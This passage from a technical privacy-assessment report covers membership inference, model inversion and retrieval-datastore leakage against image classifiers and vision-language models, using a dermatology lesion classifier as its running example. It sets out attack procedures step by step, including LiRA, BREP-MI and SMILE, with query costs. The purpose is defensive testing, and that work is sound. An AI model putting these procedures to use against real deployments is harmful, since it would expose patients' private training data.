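Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. An attacker can raise the TPR by moving the threshold, but this also raises the FPR, so a fair comparison measures the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%. At that FPR, Attacker B has a TPR of 5%, while the loss attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier had a TPR of 0%.

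### The likelihood-ratio attack

To allow for easy images, an attacker can estimate what the target would have answered with and without the image in its training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks used one threshold for all images, and that adjusting it to each image greatly improves the results. Carlini and colleagues built their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, on this idea:

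1. Collect labelled images like those the target trained on, and add the image in question.
2. Train many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random halves of this collection. About half of them will have trained on the image.
3. Run the image through every shadow model and record $p$, the probability of its correct class. Convert it to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a bell curve.
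4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the image, and another to the values from models that didn't.
5. Query the target with the image and calculate how much better its answer fits the first distribution than the second.

The last step computes a likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

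where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at the target's value. Take a photograph of a melanoma that the lesion classifier scores at 0.71, so that $\phi$ is 0.90. Suppose the shadow models average 1 if they trained on it and −1 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 6, so the answer is six times as likely if the photograph was in the training set. A textbook mole scored at 0.99 would give a ratio near 1 if the shadow models also scored it at 0.99 without training on it.

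With 256 shadow models, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, at an FPR of 0.1%. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, only about four points above the loss attack, so comparing accuracies would have hidden most of the improvement. An attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every image in the collection. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the image, and its TPR was at most 20% lower. The attacker can also strengthen the signal by querying the target model with a few shifted or mirrored copies of the image.

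### Attacks with fewer shadow models or only labels

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, for attackers who can't train hundreds of models. RMIA compares how well the target model's answers fit the image having been in the training set with how well they fit a random other image having been there instead. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, list RMIA as needing one to four extra models. With only two extra models, LiRA does little better than guessing.

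Both attacks need probabilities, but if a service returns only hard labels, an attacker can repeatedly shift, flip or blur the photograph and count how often the label stays correct. Models tend to classify altered versions of their training images more consistently. Carlini and colleagues left open whether such label-only attacks can identify members at a low FPR. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites a finding that transfer learning (starting from a pretrained model) weakens label-only attacks when combined with randomisation. Returning only the diagnosis should therefore reduce the lesion company's risk, but may not remove it.

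### How the risk falls as the dataset grows

In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) attacked models built almost exactly like the lesion classifier. They froze a public ViT-B, trained a new head on each of six image collections, and ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for four of the collections.

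| Task | Classes | 32 images per class | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13.7% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 11.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Scenes from the air (Resisc45) | 45 | 26.7% | 11.5% | 7.2% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29.0% | 11.4% | – | – |

An attacker who flagged images at random would have equal true- and false-positive rates, so TPR − FPR measures the attacker's advantage over chance. Tobaben and colleagues found that it follows a power law in $S$, the number of training images per class:

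$$\log(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = -\beta \log S - \beta_0$$

They derived the slope $\beta$ from a simplified classifier that averages the feature vectors in each class and scores a new image by its similarity to the average. If $x$ is the feature vector of one training image and $m$ is the true mean of its class, adding the image shifts its own score by about $\frac{1}{S}\langle x, x-m\rangle$. The random choice of the other training images also makes the score vary, with a standard deviation of $\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\sqrt{x^T\Sigma x}$, where $\Sigma$ describes the spread within the class. The attacker has to detect the shift against this variation, and the ratio between them is

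$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}\cdot\frac{|\langle x, x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^T\Sigma x}}$$

For large $S$, the advantage is proportional to this ratio, which gives a slope of one half. The second factor depends on the image and tends to be larger when the image is unusual for its class.

If the lesion company went from 200 to 800 photographs per class, the theoretical slope would therefore halve the attacker's advantage, since $\sqrt{4}$ is 2. The slopes that Tobaben and colleagues measured are slightly steeper at low FPRs. Their full formula also includes the number of classes, so it can give a rough forecast for the lesion classifier with its 8 classes:

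| FPR | Fitted slope | Advantage at 200 per class | Advantage at 800 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.506 | 17.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 1% | 0.555 | 9.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.1% | 0.627 | 4.5 points | 1.9 points |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate would fall from about 4.6% to 2.0%. Each patient would be safer, but because the company would now have 6,400 photographs instead of 1,600, the number an attacker could identify would rise from about 74 to 128.

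The formula fitted the data closely and predicted results for heads on a ResNet-50 fairly well. RMIA followed a similar law, though its results were noisier at low FPRs. But the formula underestimated the risk for networks trained from scratch. One trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images per class had a TPR of about 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.3% for a ViT-B head trained on 2,048 per class. Part of the gap may come from a stronger version of the attack, which also queried altered copies of each image. Still, a public backbone probably protects the patients in a small dataset, even though it makes the model easier to copy.

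### The most exposed photographs

The average TPR can understate the risk to some people. Tobaben and colleagues measured the TPR for individual images from Patch Camelyon, a two-class dataset of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, at an FPR of 10%. With 65,536 training images per class, the average TPR was 10.5%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. The most exposed image had a TPR of 49%, and one image in a thousand had a TPR of at least 19%.

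Adding training data also protects the most exposed image more slowly. The slope for that image was 0.27, so halving the attacker's advantage would take about 13 times as many training images, rather than four times as many. Increasing the number from 200 to 800 per class would reduce the advantage by less than a third.

Tobaben and colleagues then estimated how many images per class a two-class model would need to keep the TPR below about 27% at an FPR of 10%. The estimate was 160 for the average image and 7 million for the most exposed one. The 7 million figure extrapolates far beyond the largest dataset they tested, so the exact number is unreliable, but no dermatology company could expect to solve the problem by collecting more photographs.

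### Fewer classes, but fewer images in each

Narrowing a model can raise or lower this risk. In the experiments, models with fewer classes were usually harder to attack. With 32 images per class, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 21.1% for a model with 64 of the CIFAR-100 classes, 12.1% with 8 and 3.5% with 2. The trend was less regular on other datasets, and the simplified classifier predicts no effect.

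However, a specialised model often has less data for each class. Suppose a company replaces a model for 80 skin conditions, trained on 2,000 photographs of each, with a custom model for 8 conditions, trained on 200 of each. According to the fitted formula for an FPR of 0.1%, having a tenth as many classes would halve the attacker's advantage, but having a tenth as many images per class would multiply it by 4.2. The custom model would therefore give the attacker about twice the advantage.

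The company would do better to narrow the task without discarding photographs. If doctors needed to know only whether a lesion was benign or malignant, the company could retrain the model on two classes of 800 photographs instead of eight classes of 200. The formula predicts that the attacker's advantage would then be about 28% as large as with eight classes. This prediction is optimistic if the merged classes are much more varied than the original ones, so the company should check it by running LiRA on both versions of the model.

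### Robot models trained on a few hundred demonstrations

Small custom datasets are also common in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns a movement for a robot. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on sets of 190 to 226 demonstrations of simulated household tasks and kept similar demonstrations out of training as non-members. Recordings from real robots could show the inside of someone's home or the care of a patient.

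One attack tests whether a single moment of a demonstration was in the training data. It compares the movement the model returns with the recorded one and treats a close match as a sign of membership. On OpenVLA, a public model, this identified 58% of the training samples on average at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker needs the recorded movement but no probabilities from the model.

Another attack tests whether a whole demonstration was in the training set, and it doesn't need the recorded movements. OpenVLA's movements were smoother on demonstrations from its training set, and smoothness alone identified 97% of them at a reported false positive rate of 0.1%. But the test included only 100 demonstrations from outside the training set. None were falsely identified, but with so few, the true false positive rate could be as high as 3%. On a second model, π0-fast, smoothness identified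 at most 9% of the training demonstrations.

The leakage appeared early in fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues measured how often a random member scored higher than a random non-member in the single-moment attack. The rate was about 50% before fine-tuning, 80% after 1,000 training steps and 91% after 3,000. Stopping at 1,000 steps would have left the robot with a 60% success rate on its tasks, compared with about 70% later. Rounding the movements or adding noise to them reduced the leakage but made the robot much less successful. Switching off random units of the network during use was the best compromise. It lowered the leakage measure from about 92% to 72% and left the robot with a 67% success rate.

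### The argument that the threat is weak

Jebreel and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger of membership inference. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set five conditions for a real threat. One concerns the training data, and the other four assess the attack itself:

1. **The target isn't overfitted.** Its accuracy on training images is at most 10 points higher than on test images.
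2. **The target is good enough to deploy.** Its accuracy is within 5% of the best published result.
3. **The attack is reliable.** At least 95% of its flags are right when only 10% of the tested images are members.
4. **The attack is affordable.** Training two or more extra models counts as a high cost.

No attack met all four of these conditions on any dataset. Only 7 of the 37 combinations of attack and dataset with enough information met both conditions on the target. Sixteen of the 61 combinations met the reliability condition, and 8 of the 13 attacks required substantial resources. LiRA was reliable on most datasets but needed 32 to 256 extra models.

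The condition on reliability matters because most experiments test equal numbers of members and non-members, while a real attacker will usually test mostly non-members. If $\pi$ is the share of members among the tested images, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Attacker B had a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. When half the photographs were members, about 98% of its flags were correct. That share would fall to 85% if 10% of the photographs were members, and to 34% if 1% were.

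Jebreel and Sánchez tested how much LiRA depends on favourable conditions. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When they also started from a pretrained network, the TPR fell to 0.5% and the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Earlier experiments had also set the threshold using the target's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it using shadow models and assumed that 10% of the tested images were members, on average only 71% of the images flagged as members for the pretrained classifier were correctly identified.

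These results give a company good reason to prevent overfitting, which also improves the model. But the CIFAR-10 classifiers had more than ten times as many training images per class as the lesion classifier, so they provide little evidence about very small datasets. Results from Tobaben and colleagues suggest that attacks on such datasets can come close to meeting the same four conditions. A CIFAR-10 head trained on 8 images per class was 92.7% accurate, so it can't have been overfitted by more than 7.3 points. LiRA had a TPR of 46% at an FPR of 0.1%, so if 10% of the tested images were members, 98% of its flags would be correct. The head's accuracy was less than two points below the level required by the accuracy condition.

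The condition on compute also suits large networks better than small heads. Tobaben and colleagues computed each image's features once and reused them, so training a head took between a few minutes and an hour on an ordinary eight-core processor. At ten minutes per head, an attacker could train 256 shadow heads in under two days. Collecting enough labelled lesion photographs would be harder, unless the attacker were a clinic.

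The fifth condition is that membership must reveal sensitive information, which depends on the training data, not the attack. Jebreel and colleagues argue that this condition is hard to meet. Learning that a record was in a dataset reveals a person's diagnosis with certainty only if the dataset covers the whole population, because otherwise someone else could match the description. But if the dataset covers everyone, an attacker already knows that the person is in it. This argument works for an attacker who wants to infer an unknown attribute from a partial record, but less well for an insurer who holds a distinctive photograph of someone's back and wants to know whether that person attended a skin-cancer clinic. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership in a sensitive dataset can itself violate privacy.

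An attack can also harm people without meeting a standard of proof. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack succeeds if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset, however badly it does on everyone else. An insurer might act on a flag that has an 85% chance of being right, and could become more confident by using other evidence, such as the person having lived near the clinic. Jebreel and Sánchez concede that less precise flags can still provide leads for further investigation.

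The company should be careful with individual results in its own tests. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA flagged quite different images when they repeated the whole procedure with new random choices, although a ranking of images by likelihood ratio was more stable. Deleting only the photographs flagged by one test would leave other exposed patients' photographs in the training set. A flag also doesn't prove to an outsider that a company used a photograph. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed that tiny alterations can make an image from outside the training set look like a training image.

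### Differential privacy

Measures against overfitting reduce the average risk but promise nothing to any particular patient. Differential privacy does. It requires a training procedure $M$ to behave almost the same with or without any single image. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one image, and any set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in R] + \delta$$

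A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting how much each image can influence a training step and adding random noise to every step.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other training image. It also limits membership inference directly:

$$\text{TPR} \le \min\{\,e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta,\;\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})\,\}$$

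With $\delta$ at 0.00001 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can't exceed 0.27% when $\varepsilon$ is 1, or 5.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 4. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is nearly 100%, so the formal guarantee is almost worthless at this FPR, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit. The 5.5% limit covers even the most exposed photograph, while the 4.6% forecast for the unprotected lesion classifier is an average, so the similar figures don't mean that the guarantee adds little protection. If a patient has several photographs in the training set, the company should apply the guarantee to all of them together, because their influence adds up.

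The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the amount of data. Tobaben and colleagues write that it is often negligible with a good pretrained model and tens of thousands of images per class. Jebreel and colleagues consider the loss unjustified for a threat they regard as weak, and warn that even one percentage point could have serious consequences in medicine.

The simplified averaging classifier shows why added noise affects small datasets more. Suppose every feature vector has length 1, so that adding one image changes the sum for its class by at most 1. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same $\delta$, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 to each number in that sum. When the sum is divided by the number of images, the noise changes a class's similarity score by about 0.02 with 200 images and 0.0002 with 20,000. An error of 0.02 could change the diagnosis when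 two classes have nearly equal scores, but would not matter for a clear case.

The lesion company can measure how much accuracy differential privacy loses, since training a head takes little compute. It should train versions with several values of $\varepsilon$, compare their accuracy on new photographs, and separately count the melanomas each one misses. Differential privacy won't stop anyone from copying the chosen version, but the guarantee also covers every copy made from that version's answers.

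## Testing whether images can be reconstructed

In model inversion, an attacker tries to generate a picture of a class, such as one person in a face recogniser. The attacker starts with only the name of the class and has no photograph to test.

Matt Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated this on faces in 2015. Their attack starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence that the image shows the chosen person. If $P_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target $T$ gives to person $y$ for image $x$, the attacker looks for

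$$x^* = \arg\max_x P_T(y \mid x)$$

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how to change each pixel. Otherwise, the attacker has to estimate the changes from the probabilities the model returns, which takes many queries. One black-box attack needed about 20,600 queries per face before Tramèr and colleagues sped it up by first copying the model.

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that on deep networks this method produces blurry pictures that reveal little. A deep network can assign high confidence to pixel patterns that look nothing like a face, and the search easily ends at one of them.

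### Searching among realistic faces

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published an attack that searches only among realistic faces. The attacker first trains an image generator $G$ on public photographs of other people. The generator turns a list of numbers $w$ into a picture, and the attacker searches for the best list instead of the best pixels. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general objective as

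$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big[-\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big]$$

The first term is small when the target model gives the generated picture a high probability of being person $y$. The second penalises unrealistic pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The list often has 512 numbers, whereas a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528, so the attack has far fewer values to search over.

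Plug & Play Attacks (Struppek et al., 2022) use a ready-made generator of high-resolution faces, so the attacker doesn't have to train a new one for each target.

Both attacks are white-box, meaning they require the target's weights. A clinic that has solved for the lesion classifier's head effectively has those weights and can run the whole search on its own computer.

### Attacks that see only the answers

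Black-box attacks need the scores for all classes, while label-only attacks need just the top label. The table combines counts reported in *From Head to Tail* and by Kahla and colleagues. For the white-box attack, the counts are of computations on the attacker's own machine.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | One person | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | Weights | 24,000 | 995,000 |
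| Mirror, black-box version | All scores | 120,000 | 1.1 million |
| RLBMI | All scores | 80,000 | 4 million |
| SMILE | All scores | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| BREP-MI | Top label | 10,000–16,000 | 500,000–800,000 |

SMILE, the attack that *From Head to Tail* introduced, saves queries by copying the target first. The attacker sends the target 2,500 generated faces, trains a rough substitute on the scores it returns, and inverts the substitute offline. The attacker then spends 1,000 queries per person improving the result on the real target. The attack also needs a face recogniser trained on other people, which is easy to download. At $0.001 per query, the 3,500 queries for one person cost $3.50. Against a target trained to recognise 8,631 people, the reported success rate was between 39% and 74%, depending on the substitute and the generator. Plug & Play, which had access to the target's weights,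 reached at least 98%.

BREP-MI, the label-only attack by Kahla and colleagues, rests on the idea that the most typical image of a class lies far from the boundaries with other classes. It works as follows:

1. Generate faces until the target gives one of them the chosen person's label.
2. Make 32 variations by changing the list $w$ by a fixed distance $R$ in random directions, and query each one.
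3. Move $w$ away from the variations that got a different label.
4. When all 32 get the right label, increase $R$ by 30% and repeat.

BREP-MI stops when it can't find a larger distance at which every variation keeps the label. On a model that recognises 1,000 people, it succeeded 75.67% of the time, compared with 32% for Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack. Kahla and colleagues think the white-box attack often gets stuck on a picture that scores well but whose neighbours don't. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a later attack that trains substitute models on the target's labels and then inverts the substitutes. It was over 15% more successful than BREP-MI.

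Returning only the top label is therefore weak protection against inversion. It may help more when a model recognises many people, because the first step is then harder. In *From Head to Tail*, none of the 20,000 generated faces matched 65.9% of the 8,631 people.

### A person's face and a typical melanoma

The objective does not reward resemblance to any particular training image, so the attacker gets a picture that is typical of the class. In a face recogniser, where each class is one person, the picture can identify that person even if the hairstyle and lighting match none of the training photographs.

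A picture of a typical melanoma would show the irregular border and uneven colour that many melanomas share, as a textbook picture would, so it wouldn't identify any patient. Similarly, in Ho and colleagues' results, Plug & Play succeeded 74.58% of the time on a dog-breed classifier, but success meant producing a picture of the right breed, which doesn't identify any dog in the training set.

The lesion company should therefore count the patients in each class. If all 200 photographs of a rare condition came from two or three people, a typical picture might show a scar or tattoo that identifies one of them.

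The frozen backbone also limits what an attacker could reconstruct, because everything the model learned from the company's photographs is in the head's 6,152 numbers. At 4 bytes each, these take up about 25 kilobytes, or 15 bytes per photograph. That is far too little to store 1,600 pictures, though the head could hold more about a few unusual photographs than about the rest. Membership inference can still work because it only has to determine whether each photograph was in the training set. If the company fine-tuned all 86 million weights of the backbone, this argument would no longer apply.

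### Why reported success rates are too high

Most researchers score inversion with a second classifier, the evaluator, which they train on the same private photographs as the target. A reconstruction counts as a success if the evaluator labels it as the right person. Ho and colleagues rescored 27 combinations of attack, target and data with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model. They gave it each reconstruction alongside real photographs of the person and asked whether the reconstruction matched. The table gives four of the results.

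| Attack | Private images | Generator's training images | Standard score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | 530 people | Varied faces from the web | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IFGMI | 530 people | Faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLGMI | 1,000 celebrities | Other celebrities from the same collection | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| Plug & Play | 120 dog breeds | Other dog pictures | 81.98% | 74.58% |

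The most striking result is in the second row, where a generator trained on artworks almost never produced a likeness, yet the standard method counted nearly three quarters of the pictures as successes. No attack in the 27 combinations truly succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The evaluator makes these mistakes because it resembles the target. An inversion attack, like an adversarial one, searches for an image that makes the model give a particular answer, and an image that fools one model often fools another trained on the same task. To check this explanation, Ho and colleagues labelled ordinary photographs of strangers with the same names as the reconstructions. In one experiment, the evaluator accepted only 0.9% of these photographs, but 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected.

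Some of Gemini's scores may still be too high. On 215 reconstructions that people had judged, it accepted 95% of those they accepted and 23% of those they rejected. The attacks remain a threat despite the criticism, since rescoring lowered BREP-MI's success rate only from 80.94% to 72.91%. The figures for SMILE come from the standard method and could be inflated.

### Models that answer in words

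A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text, so an attacker has to find a picture that makes a whole answer likely. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, fine-tuned four open models to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. Their attack is white-box. It adds up the loss over the pieces of the name, giving more weight to pieces for which the model pays more attention to the picture:

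$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i L_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss for token $i$ of the answer, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention from that token to the image. Human raters judged that between 53% and 61% of the reconstructions matched the private images. That range includes one test on dog breeds instead of faces, where the match rate was 55%.

The scoring methods disagreed here too, but not always in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-VL, raters accepted 54% of the faces, a general-purpose model 32%, and the standard evaluator 13%. Nguyen and colleagues also reconstructed images of celebrities from the publicly released LLaVA-v1.6, which they hadn't fine-tuned. The likenesses to the training photographs shown beside them are suggestive, but a few pairs of pictures aren't enough to estimate how often the attack would work.

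### Training choices and what they cost

Freezing a model's early layers during transfer learning should make inversion harder, because the private images then don't affect those layers. This defence is very effective by the standard score. Ho and colleagues rescored it and three other defences, using the Plug & Play attack against a ResNet-101 that recognises 530 people.

| Training choice | Target's accuracy | Standard score | Gemini's score |
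|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.86% | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| Transfer learning with early layers frozen | 92.51% | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Fewer skip connections | 92.98% | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Fewer skip connections, trained in two stages | 94.16% | 42.52% | 18.44% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 16.56% | 10.54% |

Skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer. Negative label smoothing trains the model towards values slightly above 1 for the correct class and slightly below 0 for the others.

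Transfer learning cut the standard score by 50 points but Gemini's score by less than four, and it lowered accuracy by more than two points. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing layers makes the target less like the evaluator, so images that fool the target no longer fool the evaluator too. If so, much of the drop in the standard score came from fewer scoring errors, not better protection. Two-stage training with fewer skip connections did better on both counts and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Negative label smoothing gave the most protection but lowered accuracy the most.

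These results come from one network and one white-box attack. *From Head to Tail* found that defences, including transfer learning, hinder black-box attacks much more than white-box ones. With transfer learning, the black-box attack SMILE succeeded against 20% of people on one target and 10% on another, compared with 82% and 35% for the white-box attack Plug & Play. The defence reduced accuracy by about one point. But these are standard scores, so they may overstate the protection from transfer learning in the same way. The lesion company froze its entire backbone, which none of the experiments did.

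A company can also defend a model by changing how it produces its answers. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues had a face classifier label many noisy copies of each submitted image and return a label based on all of them. Small changes to an image then rarely change the answer, which removes the signal that a label-only attack relies on. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. At a milder setting, where 21% of attacks succeeded, the model was 98.4% accurate. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy to 61.7% for a similar attack success rate.

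Classifying many copies takes more computation per query, and Jin and colleagues found that the method doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model. An attacker could therefore try to train a substitute on the protected answers and invert the substitute instead.

### When the system looks up stored photographs

A company can use retrieval to customise a system without training it on private images. The system keeps the images in a datastore, finds those most similar to the user's picture, and passes them to a general-purpose model that produces the answer. A dermatology service might use this to show a doctor a comparable earlier case. But because the datastore holds the full photographs, an attacker may obtain near-copies of real images instead of typical ones.

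In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) measured this risk on systems that return an image as their answer. They built three such systems, each on a public collection that stood in for a private one, and tried two image generators in each. The attacker knew only what the service was for, had some unrelated images from the same field, and sent 2,500 queries, using earlier answers to choose later queries. The last column gives the share of retrieved images that the system reproduced, judged by matching local details such as edges and corners.

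| Datastore | Images stored | Different images retrieved | Share of datastore | Share of retrieved images reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 909–999 | 1.1–1.3% | 61–65% |
| Document scans | 10,537 | 923–1,043 | 8.8–9.9% | 23–54% |
| General web images | 14,154 | 631–748 | 4.5–5.3% | 34–66% |

The radiology system leaked up to 611 different images. Queries that adapted to earlier answers retrieved up to 5.6 times as many images as queries that didn't. The last 500 queries of the attack found only a fifth to a third as many new images as the first 500. If 2,500 queries can retrieve about 1,000 images, they could in principle retrieve most of a datastore of 1,600, so a small datastore is more exposed in this respect.

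The measure used for the last column also classed 5.2% to 12.7% of unrelated pairs as matches, so the shares in that column are upper limits. Under a stricter pixel-by-pixel comparison, 103 to 264 radiology images counted as leaked. Some document "copies" kept the page layout, but their text was illegible noise. Jica and colleagues ran each configuration once, on systems without the safeguards that a commercial service might have.

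They suggest blocking answers that too closely resemble a stored image, but haven't tested this. The filter would also block legitimate answers, since a doctor who asks for a comparable case wants to see a real one. The lesion company could avoid this problem by returning only the diagnosis. Even that might leak information, as Jica and colleagues cite an earlier attack that could detect whether a given image was in a datastore and obtain its caption.

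A datastore of feature vectors may not protect the images they were computed from. *TrustCLIP* (2026) used a public image generator to reconstruct privacy-revealing images from CLIP's features. It proposes an extra trained layer that makes images harder to reconstruct while keeping the features useful.

### Running and scoring the test

An assessor should start by checking what each class represents. If classes are people, or if a few patients supplied most of a class, a full inversion test is worthwhile. For a classifier like the lesion company's, with many patients in every class, testing for membership inference is probably more urgent.

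1. **Attack with the weights first.** The company has them, and so does anyone who extracts a good copy. A strong, recent white-box attack gives a rough upper limit, whereas the 2020 attack did worse than a label-only one. The assessor should then run a black-box attack on exactly what the service returns, at several query budgets.
2. **Keep private people out of the generator.** Its training images should include nobody from the target's training set. It is also worth trying a generator trained on a different collection, because other people from the same collection can make the attack look easier than it would be for an outsider.
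3. **Include a baseline without access.** The assessor should have the generator make pictures without consulting the target, and score them in the same way. A generator that can draw a melanoma from the word alone will "succeed" without learning anything from the company's model.
4. **Use people to check the scorer.** General-purpose models are cheap scorers: Ho and colleagues rated 71,880 reconstructions for about $21. But ChatGPT-5 at first refused about 80% of their face comparisons, and any model can make mistakes. Human raters should therefore judge a sample of the reconstructions without knowing which are controls.

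The sample makes it possible to correct the scorer's result. If the scorer accepts a share $h$ of the reconstructions that people accept and a share $f$ of those they reject, and its overall acceptance rate is $s$, then

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \frac{s-f}{h-f}$$

With $h$ at 95% and $f$ at 15%, a raw score of 28% would mean a true rate of about 16%. Both shares should be measured on the attack under test, because they can vary widely between attacks. Testing more people narrows the margin of error, which is about 14 points either way with 50 people and a success rate near 50%.

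When a class covers many patients, a reconstruction that is recognisable as that class isn't enough to show a leak. The lesion company could mix 100 melanoma photographs from its training set with 100 melanoma photographs from patients it didn't train on, and find the closest match to each reconstruction. If the model reveals nothing about individual photographs, about half the matches should be training images. A much larger share would suggest copying, as long as the reconstructions differ from one another. In that case, the company should inspect the closest pairs by eye.

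A retrieval system needs its own test, on a separate installation filled with photographs that the company is free to expose. The assessor should count how many different stored images the test recovers, and how many of those are recognisable. Jica and colleagues' three similarity measures often gave conflicting results, so it's best to use several. It's also best to set each threshold on pairs of unrelated images from the same datastore, because some unrelated images look alike, as two radiology scans can even when they show different patients.

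## Choosing how to narrow the deployment

A company that finds its model exposed can restrict the deployment in seven ways. It can admit fewer users, allow fewer queries, return less detailed answers, accept fewer kinds of image, offer fewer classes, keep the weights on its own server, and build the model from private components. Each restriction takes away something that certain attacks need, so the choice depends on which attacks the company is most worried about.

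### Fewer users

A service with fewer users has fewer possible attackers, whatever the attack, but one attacker is enough to copy a model and publish the copy. Suppose each clinic has a 1% chance per year of employing someone who tries. The chance that at least one of the 40 clinics employs such a person is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. With 400 clinics, it would be 98%. These figures assume that all users are equally dangerous, but a clinic has far more suitable photographs than most of the strangers a login keeps out. A login also fails if someone steals a clinic's password.

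Restricting access can also matter legally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) when regulators may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous. Running an anonymous model could fall outside the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, although the photographs that clinics upload would still be personal data. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data from it, or obtain the data through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough if a few patients are much more exposed than the rest.

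Paragraphs 41 to 46 of the opinion deal with access. Regulators should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, including what they cost and how long they take. Regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods, and a model that only employees can use. They may also expect different levels of testing for the two. But they should also consider direct access to the model, access by people the company never meant to admit, and unintended disclosure.

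The forty clinics fall between the two examples. The lesion company would have to test what someone who stole the weights could learn, as well as what a clinic could learn from the model's answers, to claim that its model is anonymous. In 2024 the EDPB was planning guidelines on anonymisation, so the company should check whether newer guidance has changed the test for anonymity.

### Fewer queries

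A query limit works only against attacks that need more queries than an honest user does. At 50 photographs a day, a clinic would need about 1,100 years to run a data-free attack with 20 million queries, but only 16 days to send the 769 queries needed to solve for the lesion classifier's head. A limit low enough to prevent the second attack would make the service useless to doctors.

Users can also pool their allowances. If all 40 clinics worked together, they would reach 769 queries in half a day and 10,000 in five days. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) similarly point out in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* that defences don't work against colluding users if they analyse each user's queries separately.

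A query limit hardly affects an insurer who wants to run membership inference on one photograph, but it restricts how many people the insurer can check.

### Less detailed answers

Returning only the diagnosis would stop a clinic from calculating the exact weights of the model's head. It would also make the model harder to copy, mainly for outsiders who don't have lesion photographs.

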